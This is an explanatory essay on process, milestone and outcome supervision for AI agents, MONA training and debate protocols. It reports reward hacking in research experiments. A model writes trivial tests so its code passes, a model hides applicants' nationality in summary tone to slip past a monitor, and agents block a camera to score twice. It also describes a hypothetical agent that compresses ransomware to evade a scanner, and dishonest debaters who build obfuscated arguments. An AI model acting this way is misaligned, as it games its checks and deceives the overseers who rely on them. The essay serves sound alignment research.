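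In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained some models to score solutions to maths problems using labels for each step, and others using labels for the whole solution. A larger model supplied the step labels for this comparison. Each scoring model then picked one of 500 solutions to each problem. The models trained on step labels picked significantly better solutions, whatever the amount of training data. But the solutions were already written, so this comparison does not show what a model would learn to write if the step scores were its reward.

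Developers have since found reasons to avoid step-level scoring models. Labeling steps takes people a lot of work, and an agent can learn to exploit a model that predicts their labels. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) mentions this second problem and the cost of running such a model. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the scores may become less reliable in situations unfamiliar to the agent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, showed how much a model could learn directly from outcomes.

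Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, then gave a theoretical reason to doubt that step labels are necessary. They start with a record of past runs that contains every action but only the total reward for each run. The learner looks for the step rewards whose sums best match these totals, and then uses them as if someone had supplied them. With high probability, its error in estimating how much reward a policy will earn is at most about

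H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the recorded runs cover what the new policy would do. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy would take an action in a state to how often the recorded runs did.

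Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The difference could still be large, since for a fixed error and a fixed C, the bound allows the number of runs to grow with the cube of H. The result also assumes that the runs already exist, the total is the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function is among those the learner considers, and C is not too large.

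The assumption about C matters most for late-value plans. Suppose a plan involves ten decisions with two options each, and the options in past runs were chosen by coip flip. Only about 1 run in 1,024 got all ten decisions right, but about half got any given decision right. If each correct decision adds value separately, C is only 2, and the learner can piece together the best plan from runs that each got part of it right. But if the plan has value only when all ten decisions are correct, the state has to record the earlier decisions. The state just before success is then rare in the data, and C rises to 1,024. The theorem therefore gives much weaker guarantees for plans whose parts are worthless separately.

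The guarantee can also fail when the agent gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an efficient method for learning from outcomes while exploring, but it also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes alone takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the reward function. With feedback on each step, known methods need a number of attempts that grows only with the square of the number of dimensions.

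Other estimates of the benefit of step feedback are more modest. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), learning to check a chain of n reasoning steps takes about n/ln n times fewer examples with step labels than with outcome labels alone. That is 6.7 times fewer for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100.

These results are about how many examples a learner needs when its feedback on each step is correct. In Jia and Chen's formal setting, the step rewards are part of the final total. The bonus of 3 on route A is not part of any total the designer cares about, so the theorems don't show whether adding it is safe.

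Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding an agent for the advantage of each step is optimal, whereas rewarding it for the estimated value of each step may not be. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what some reference policy would do on average in the same state. Suppose A takes three moves and B takes two, with payoffs of 6 and 8 that come only at the end. If the agent receives the estimated value at every move, A earns 3 × 6 = 18 and B earns 2 × 8 = 16, so the agent prefers A just because it is longer. If the reference policy picks each route half the time, its average payoff is 7. The advantages then add up to −1 for A and +1 for B, so an agent rewarded for advantage prefers B. This is closely related to potential-based shaping, because an action's advantage is its expected reward after shaping, with the reference policy's value estimates as the potential.

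### Agents that learn from milestones

Milestone feedback falls between process supervision, which labels every step, and outcome supervision, which labels only the final result. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes it as feedback on every k-th step, which requires fewer labels than process supervision and gives the learner more information than outcome supervision. Two projects from 2026 show that such feedback can improve agents' performance on tasks with many steps.

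Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to use websites. They had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divide each task into four milestones, such as opening an online shop's order history and then finding the latest order. A second model learned to estimate an agent's progress by training on runs in which another model had checked off the milestones. During training, the agent received a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0.3 times any change in its estimated progress.

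On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 web tasks, this training raised the success rate of the small model Gemma 3 12B from 6.4 to 43.0 percent. Most of that gain came from training on example solutions, which alone brought the model to 30.9 percent. The full method without the milestone reward reached about 35 percent, so the reward added roughly 8 percentage points. The agent got stuck partway in about 21 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent after training on examples alone, but it more often stopped at a wrong answer.

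This reward resembles a potential-based one but doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out the discount factor, and the agent keeps its progress score at the end. Even without discounting, a run that succeeds after skipping milestones can therefore earn less than one that succeeds after completing them all. Discounting lowers the value of late successes further. Wang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces a reward twenty steps away to about 12 percent of its value, so in theory a few quick milestones could outweigh it. Their main comparison methods used the same factor, so late rewards would have been discounted even without milestones. MONA, which trains an agent on an overseer's approval of each step, goes further and gives a step no credit for later rewards.

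Completing every milestone was an informative but incomplete sign of success. Of the runs that completed them all, 79 percent succeeded, but only 60 percent of successful runs had completed them all, partly because the agent sometimes found a valid route around them. An overseer who stopped every run that missed a milestone would therefore have rejected 40 percent of the successes. That share might be higher for an agent that had not already learned from milestone rewards, as this one had.

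Qian and colleagues derived milestones from their agent's own attempts instead of asking another model to write them. The agent tried each task eight times, and they combined the attempts into a map of the states it had visited. States common in successful attempts became candidate milestones, and states that appeared only in failures could become traps. They gave more weight to candidates with stronger evidence, then checked whether reaching them brought the agent closer to the goal and whether the actions leading there did better than the alternatives. The agent gains reward for moving towards a milestone and doesn't lose it for moving away, so the theorem doesn't cover this reward either.

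The experiments tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, where an agent must buy a product that matches a request. GraphGPO, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, rewards each step based on its distance from a successful end.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, as Qian and colleagues reproduced it | 91.5% | 74.8% |
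| MileGPO with unweighted, unchecked milestones | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

The gain on WebShop is uncertain because GraphGPO's developers had reported 78.65 percent for their own method, essentially the same as MileGPO's result. In the middle row, which is more relevant to the dispute about milestones, Qian and colleagues rewarded every candidate milestone equally, without further checks, and the agent did slightly worse than with no milestones. So even on short tasks with a clear goal, rewarding states that often precede success can make an agent less likely to succeed.

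### Would these tests have revealed a lost strategy?

They mostly would not, because the main results count how many tasks the agent completed, and a route worth 6 and a route worth 8 both count as successes. If milestone rewards had pushed an agent from B to A, its success rate would have stayed the same. WebShop is a partial exception because it also grades how well a purchase matches the request. That score rose from 88.2 to 90.3, so the milestones did not lead the agent to settle for poorer purchases on WebShop.

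The tasks were also short, with at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 30 in WebShop, and most had an obvious procedure. For example, checking an order requires opening the order history. Few of these tasks are likely to allow an unusual strategy that looks useless for most of its steps and then does much better than the standard one.

Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against a loss of variety. When both agents got eight attempts at each task, the one trained on milestones still led by 7.5 percentage points. If milestones had confined it to a few standard routes, its lead should have shrunk with more attempts, because an agent with more varied strategies gains more from trying again. The agent trained on milestones also did at least as well on all five kinds of website as a Gemma model trained with WebRL, a leading method without milestones. These results make a large loss of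 useful variety less likely on tasks of this kind, but they don't show what would happen where the best strategy shows no early progress.

Both methods also favoured strategies the agent could already manage. MileGPO takes its milestones from successful attempts, so it has none from routes that have never succeeded. Wang and colleagues describe an "amplification bias" in their own method, meaning that the method helps most on tasks whose early stages the agent has mastered. If the agent can't reach the first milestone, it has to learn from the final reward alone.

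A direct test would give agents a task with two known routes, one that shows steady progress and one that shows none but ends better. Researchers would train identical agents with and without milestone rewards, allow them the same number of attempts, and count how often each found the better route. They could also test Wang and colleagues' idea of gradually reducing the milestone rewards during training. In the two-route example, this would eventually restore B's lead of 8 to 6, but by then the agent might have learned to choose A so consistently that it rarely tried anything else.

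## Training an agent only on steps its overseer approves

Discounting reduces the influence of late rewards on an agent's training. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method from Google DeepMind, removes that influence altogether (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The training is myopic, or short-sighted. The agent may still carry out long plans, but training teaches it only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance. If requiring overseers to understand plans in advance makes them miss good ones whose value comes late, the loss should be easiest to see with MONA.

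### One step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that leads to the largest total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ the discount factor. The later terms teach the agent to prepare for things. Myopic training keeps only r₀, which would be useless for most long tasks because their early steps earn nothing. MONA therefore trains the agent to maximise

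r₀ + a₀.

Here a₀ is the approval reward, which depends on how useful the overseer expects the step to be for the rest of the task. The overseer sets it without seeing what the step leads to.

When a run ends well, ordinary training makes all the actions that led to the success more likely. MONA adjusts each action using only the two rewards for that step, so a success at step ten does not reinforce the preparation at step three.

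In the earlier example, route A has a payoff of 6 and route B has a payoff of 8. If the overseer judges both correctly, the agent learns to take B. If the overseer thinks B is worth only 5, the agent learns to take A and keeps taking it, even after completing B by chance many times and receiving the 8, because MONA never credits the first step with the final payoff. In reward shaping, a misleading potential only delays the discovery of B, because the final payoff eventually outweighs it. The overseer could raise its estimate after watching B succeed, but basing approval on observed outcomes brings back the problem MONA is meant to solve.

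That problem is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measured reward in a way the designer didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues focus on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They think these are harder to catch than single-step hacks, because a longer sequence gives the agent more ways to tamper with the evaluation and can take it into situations that people don't understand. Using a causal model of the training process, they prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to fool whoever approves the current step.

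Rewarding individual steps does not have this effect by itself. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2025) that "process supervision" now usually means rewarding each step but still training the agent to maximise the total reward. An agent trained that way can accept a lower reward now to get a higher one later.

### Coding, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks that an agent could hack in two or more steps. In their main comparison, they trained agents on the same rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

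In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then a program that did little more than pass them. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the thorough tests.

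Filan asked why MONA would prevent trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct and would get full marks in the first step. Lindner answered that MONA doesn't reward trivial tests more than good ones, so training doesn't push the model towards them. But Lindner suspected that the grader scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and the team had not tried a grader without that tendency. The result may therefore depend on the overseer having at least a vague sense of what a good first step looks like.

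In the loan task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but made better decisions than the permitted information allowed. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its performance fell sharply. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when making the decision. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

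The monitor mattered less than the design suggests. In one experiment the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its summaries. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later rewards can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused this.

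In the camera task, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the task as soon as it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score twice. Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each step on how valuable it would be to an agent that behaved as intended. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole, while agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera.

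In all three tasks, the strategy with the delayed reward is the bad one. Blocking the camera takes extra moves that earn nothing at first but later double the reward. MONA treats this the same way as spending seven years on the origins of a disease, since the agent learns either strategy only if the overseer approves of its early steps. The experiments show that withholding credit can stop bad long-term strategies, but none of the tasks includes a good one that the overseer would have failed to recognise.

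### How far approval may depend on outcomes

An overseer worried about missing good plans might approve steps based on what they would lead to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the quality of that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy detected it without being trained to. Removing credit for the agent's own later steps did not prevent this, because the approval still rewarded whatever made the outcome look good.

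They describe six ways of setting the approval reward, starting with the most restrictive.

| How the overseer sets the approval reward | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer complete the task in person | One of the safest options, but excludes plans the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Still quite safe, and allows plans the overseer can judge but not carry out |
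| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Allows more plans, but the predictor may foresee a high score without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Completes the task in person, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can learn to nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent complete the task in a simulator and judges the result | Prevents only hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out |
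| Lets the agent complete the task in reality and calculates the reward as ordinary training would | Equivalent to ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The loan task shows the problem with the third. In a prediction market, traders bet on outcomes, so those who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly bet on a high score, and an overseer who saw only the price would reward the hack.

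Foreseeing more can therefore make an overseer less safe. The conversation with Filan used the example of an AI that proposes a new corporate structure. An overseer who doesn't foresee a profit has no reason to approve it, and one who sees that the money would come from something shady rejects it. The danger is that an overseer who predicts the profit but not its source might approve it. Lindner thought this combination was unlikely when a person thinks a proposal through, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

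This matters for milestones because a checked milestone is an outcome. If the agency rewards an AI for an accurate blood test in year four and applies that reward to all four years of work, it is using ordinary training over a four-year period. Under MONA, the agency could use the test result to judge what the AI should do in year five, but not to reward the choices the AI made in year one.

The overseer can also choose something in between by giving the agent credit for a limited number of later steps, M. The agent then maximises

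r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹr_M + a,

where a is the approval reward for the step that comes next. Rewards within this horizon can count almost fully, and rewards beyond it do not count at all. If route B takes five moves and the horizon covers all of them, the agent can learn B from its payoff even though the overseer sees no merit in it. If the horizon covers only three, the agent depends on the overseer's opinion of a half-finished route.

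The overseer therefore has to understand a plan in advance if its value arrives after the horizon. In the camera task, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Lindner advises making each step as long as possible without giving the agent time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. A seven-year step seems unlikely to be safe, so the origins plan would have to rely on approval.

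### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA will not learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. Their example, like Byrnes's, is AlphaGo's Move 37, which turned out to be brilliant. They write that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

AlphaGo could safely learn Move 37 because the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is good whether or not anyone understands it. When the reward only approximates what people want, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. Move 37 therefore illustrates the drawback of MONA in a setting where there is little reason to use it.

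Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that AlphaGo's Move 37 is a good example. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. Filan thought some of the opening moves that Go programs have introduced were better examples, because people understood why they worked only after following the play for perhaps ten moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An overseer who looked ten moves ahead could have approved many of these. Lindner added that a team of experts debating Move 37 might have approved it too.

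But for the agent to learn the best move, the overseer has to rank it first, not just tolerate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer gives a conventional move a 52 percent chance of winning and Move 37 a 50 percent chance, when Move 37's real chance is 56 percent. The agent learns the conventional move because it earns more approval, even though the overseer doesn't consider Move 37 a blunder. If looking ten moves ahead raises the overseer's estimate for Move 37 to 54 percent, the agent learns Move 37, although the overseer still underrates it. Filan's account of the commentators suggests that they would have allowed Move 37, but not that they would have ranked it first.

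### Byrnes's case that the cost is very large

Byrnes criticised this kind of training in 2023, before it was called MONA. Byrnes agrees that it would stop developers from accidentally rewarding an AI for small, unnoticed grabs for power, but objects that an advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant.

Byrnes compares the AI to an employee who believes that the world will end when they press "Send" on an email, after which their boss will judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea. Real employees may be lazy or indifferent, but they know that somebody will read the email and that they will see their boss again next week. The AI has no such concern, and its training gives it a reason to advance the project only to the extent that the overseer can recognise an advance, so the overseer has to supply all the direction.

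The overseer usually lacks the context to judge the AI's steps. By the middle of a project, the AI has findings and hunches that the overseer doesn't share. Byrnes thinks the overseer would often have to redo much of the project to recognise the right step, such as the email to the bolt supplier. If the overseer puts in less effort than that, Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the overseer had carried it out alone.

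Requests for information are particularly hard for an overseer to judge. Suppose an AI is designing a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor that cars use to measure distances. It says it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for a certain kind of laser pulse and asks to buy a safety standard for $225. The overseer can check whether a person would be unsure about this, but not whether the AI is. Training will therefore favour asking for information that seems useful to the overseer over asking for information the AI needs. This problem is especially serious for the origins plan, which consists of seven years of research. The value of each experiment depends on what the researcher doesn't yet know, and an overseer may misjudge that even if they understand the biology well.

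Byrnes's remaining argument, the one about Move 37, is that overseers can't reward an action for reasons they don't understand. Thorough AI-assisted audits reduce this problem, but Byrnes doubts that they remove it.

All three arguments assume that future AI will rely on a form of reinforcement learning similar to the way a human brain learns over a lifetime. Byrnes expects this, but warns that the conclusions might not apply to language models. This matters because a language model has learned a great deal from human writing before anyone starts rewarding its steps. If most of its proposals are already sensible, the overseer doesn't have to find one useful proposal among a million random ones. In a small example from the loan task, the MONA model put useful financial information in its summary even though no reward in the first step encouraged it to. Lindner's explanation was that the model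 probably had this habit already, and that the applications were short enough to repeat almost in full. Such habits would help less with an unprecedented plan, since human writing contains few examples of anything like it.

### Can overseers recognise what they could not invent?

The main reply to Byrnes is that judging an idea is easier than having it. Lindner often thinks a student's research proposal is great but would never have come up with it. An agent trained on such judgements could become much better at research than the person making them, and better still if top researchers did the judging. Lindner claims that this agent could be good enough to do things like automate alignment research, but not that it would match an agent successfully trained on outcomes.

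This is a good answer to the claim that an agent can never surpass its overseer, but a weaker answer to the problem of context. A reader who knows the field can understand a research proposal on its own, whereas a step halfway through a project may make sense only in light of everything before it. The example also doesn't show whether the proposals that impressed Lindner succeeded, and people make many errors when they judge plans on paper. In the online discussion of a blog post about the method, also titled *MONA*, one participant pointed out that the argument fails if judging an idea is harder than producing it, because the overseer is then in effect working alone and the agent adds nothing.

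Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could argue for an action before the overseer sets the approval reward, which would supply some of the missing context. They note that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can earn approval with a persuasive argument for a poor action. Byrnes expects such explanations to become more elaborate over time and eventually turn into manipulation.

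Another participant in the discussion of *MONA* suggested having AI debaters argue over which of two possible next steps is better until a human can decide. The human would reward steps for being understandable as well as for making progress, and would score a leap they couldn't follow lower than a series of small steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap was correct. Where small steps can reach the same conclusion, this rule just slows the agent down, but where only a leap can reach it, the rule trains the agent not to make that leap, which is what critics of milestones fear.

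Rohin Shah, senior author on the original paper, argues that approval doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu". The next sensible steps are to go back and then click "Book". The overseer can see what has happened so far and is unlikely to immediately repeat the mistake. Shah expects the resulting agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click.

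The restaurant example works because the mistake becomes obvious within seconds and is easy to undo. If the agency wrongly approves the study of a certain protein, it may not find out for years. Late-value plans are hurt most by the opposite mistake, failing to approve a good step, which leaves the overseer nothing to notice. The camera task gives Shah's argument some support, since agents with a long enough horizon could still do well with very noisy approval. But that noise was random, so it didn't consistently count against unfamiliar options. An overseer who consistently undervalues unfamiliar ideas will train the agent to avoid them.

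Approval can also help an agent reach a distant reward. Lindner told Filan that in some experiments the MONA agent found good first steps much more easily because it was rewarded for them immediately. It then did more of its exploring from good positions. An agent trained this way may complete an ambitious plan that it would never have completed by trial and error, if the overseer is right about the early steps.

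The last reply is that the drawback is real but will sometimes be worth accepting. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They worry about more capable systems, such as a hypothetical agent trained to make money that discovers it can do so by emailing ransomware. A basic scanner would catch the malicious code, but if developers used the scanner's warnings as a training signal, a capable agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. MONA would not reward an agent for learning this, because compressing the code would not make the step look any better to the overseer.

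Byrnes also expects the loss in value from using MONA to be small for current systems and to grow as AI becomes more capable. The disagreement is about whether the danger MONA prevents grows faster than this loss. Farquhar and colleagues say this depends on how good or bad the incomprehensible strategies are and how likely an agent is to learn each kind. Their experiments don't estimate either.

### Learned overseers and longer tasks

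In the original camera task, approval was based on exact calculations of each step's value, which no overseer of a real project has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced these calculations with two small models trained on examples of the agent's steps. One model estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval reward was the difference between the two.

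| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Completed the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, from the original data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best calibrated run | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes its poor performance mainly to this. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of less accurate approval from the effect of less training. The absence of hacking is also not very reassuring, because an agent that rarely completes the simple task may not be competent enough to carry out the hack.

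The larger gap is the lack of tests on realistic tasks. Farquhar and colleagues' language models worked on tasks with two steps, and Lindner said realistic demonstrations were the main goal the project hadn't achieved. The team had tried more complex tasks, but at the time they struggled to get even ordinary reinforcement learning to work over many steps. By mid-2025 Lindner expected this to be much easier. Lindner would start with a task for which developers want the best possible agent and then compare ways of giving approval, since nobody yet knows which would let an agent perform well over a long project.

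To measure how much performance is lost under MONA, researchers would also need a task with an excellent strategy that the overseer underrates. Filan proposed using Go. Researchers would train an agent using position estimates from a program about as good as a strong amateur as the approval reward, then see how far the agent could surpass the program. They could compare this agent with an otherwise identical one trained on wins and losses. Because winning is the goal of Go, a reward for winning can't be misspecified, so any lasting difference in strength would measure how much performance is lost by relying on the program's approval. Repeating the experiment with stronger overseers, or with overseers that look ten moves ahead, would show how quickly that gap shrinks as the overseer improves.

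## Plans that do not split into checkable parts, and the cost of rejecting them

An overseer who can't judge a long plan as a whole can try to judge its parts, but this works only if the plan can be split into parts that can be checked separately. Some plans have to undo their own progress. Others have parts that are useful only together, or rest on an argument that may contain a mistake nobody can locate. An overseer who insists on checkable parts will reject all of these plans. Whether that is a mistake depends on their benefits and on what problems the overseer might miss.

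### Progress that has to be undone

Putting the next piece of a Rubik's Cube in place usually means moving pieces that were already right, so the number of correctly placed pieces, an obvious milestone, can fall on the way to a solution. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if a solver can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. The cube's natural subgoals are not serializable, and all the published solutions Korf knew of undid finished work at some point.

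Korf tested four rough measures of progress on the smaller 2×2×2 cube. Its 3,674,160 possible states are few enough for a computer to work out how far each one is from being solved. The average distance is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. One measure counted the pieces in the right position and orientation, and another added up the moves each piece would need on its own. None of the four correlated positively with closeness to the solution. The states that looked closest to solved were further away than average, much like the dead ends near the goal in Lehman and Stanley's mazes.

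Korf got around this with macros, fixed sequences of moves that may disturb earlier subgoals but restore them all by the end and achieve one more. Checks are therefore reliable only at the end of each macro, and can mislead if made partway through. Similarly, if a health agency closes old hospital wards before it opens new ones, counting beds halfway through would make a good plan look like it was failing.

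Working in checkable chunks can make the solution longer. In the worst case, a solution built from macros is longer than the shortest one by a factor equal to the number of subgoals. The loss may be smaller in practice, since Korf's program solved the full-size Rubik's Cube in about as many moves as an average human solver, or fewer.

A plan may also be hard to split only because someone chose the wrong milestones. Early AI programs had trouble stacking blocks when their subgoals were "A on B" and "B on C", because doing these in the wrong order meant taking the stack apart again. Korf points out that adding one subgoal, putting the bottom block on the table, lets a program build upwards without undoing anything. *Fast and Precise* (2022) described a system that generates its own subgoals at various distances and quickly discards those it can't reach. The system did significantly better than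 earlier hierarchical planners on several problems, including the Rubik's Cube.

A milestone can be good without being checkable. For Rubik's Cube, "one move closer to the solution" would be a perfect subgoal, and a solver would never have to undo it, but Korf could not tell whether a state met it without searching through everything.

### Parts that are useful only together

Suppose the treatment at the end of the origins plan needs two drugs, neither of which has any effect alone. Only one pair among the 20 candidate drugs works. If the agency requires each drug to show some effect before testing it further, it will run 20 trials and drop all 20 drugs. Testing every pair would take 190 trials, but it would find the treatment.

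In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) compares clues in problem solving to the clicks of a defective safe. Suppose the safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. If each dial clicks at the right setting, a burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. If the dials are silent, the burglar has to try about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations, or 5 × 10¹⁹, which is infeasible.

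If an AI has worked out the combination without relying on clicks, an overseer who demands a click after the first dial will reject the right answer. With a real safe, the overseer could avoid this mistake by entering the whole combination and trying the handle. Testing the origins plan in the same way would take ten years.

A part of a plan can be checkable even if it is useless on its own. No module of the James Webb Space Telescope could take pictures by itself, but engineers could check each one because they understood how the modules would work together. Checking is difficult when only the AI understands how the parts of a plan would work together.

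### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The overseer could then ask the AI to argue for its plan. One proposal for making such arguments trustworthy is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a human judges. When an argument is too long for the judge to read, the debaters split it into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about, and repeat until they reach a claim the judge can check. Proponents hoped that following one such path would be enough for the judge to trust the whole argument.

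In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried this with human debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test proves that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal any factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, since almost every small range contains no factor.

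The dishonest debater can insist that the honest argument also has a mistake somewhere. So the judge faces two long arguments, and nearly every step the judge checks in either is correct. In this example, the judge might notice that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But for all the physics questions they had been studying, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments that were harder to tell from honest ones.

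They also give a recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that this claim implies the answer. The debater defends the new claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything, without needing to know which assumptions are false.

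Spot checks are unlikely to catch the error in a long argument that a single wrong step can break. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the mistake about once in 10,000 debates. If the argument were robust enough to fail only when at least a tenth of its steps were wrong, the same 100 checks would almost always expose a failure. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust arguments that are small enough or robust enough to check in this way, but they believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

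This problem also affects honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano show two partly completed examples in which each argument already had about 30 steps, and the largest disagreement about any final step was whether it was nearly certain or 96 percent likely. If 30 steps must all hold and each has an independent 96 percent chance, the conclusion has only a 29 percent chance. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

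An overseer who accepts only arguments they can check step by step will reject much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably confident about far more than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because their confidence often comes from experience and from concepts the layperson doesn't have. An AI may be in the same situation. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of an argument that a human can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

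### A debate that rejects fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low and splits that one, and this repeats until they reach a question for the human judge. In each round the prover scores only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it scores more if the error is large.

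Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can't do much better than pick a subclaim at random. It will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if it repeats this, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The estimator can keep treating the original claim as false without locating the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any prover without much more computation than the prover uses, as long as each split produces only a few subclaims.

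An estimator can also defeat some true arguments this way, by assigning a little doubt to many subclaims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are combined. The argument is more robust when ρ is smaller.

When a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, so a 1 percent chance of error in each can add up to 10 percent. When it rests on three lines of evidence and any two are enough, ρ is only 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels,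 that is about a fifth when ρ is 1.5 and one ten-thousandth when ρ is 10. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the team later corrected it.)

If a true argument can be split efficiently only in unstable ways, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. The origins plan, which depends entirely on one connecting guess, would probably fail this test. The agency might help it pass by testing the guess in three independent ways, which would cost more but make the plan depend less on any single result.

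### Why plans without stable stages often go unfinished

Simon offers a more general reason to be wary of plans that can't be split. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on.

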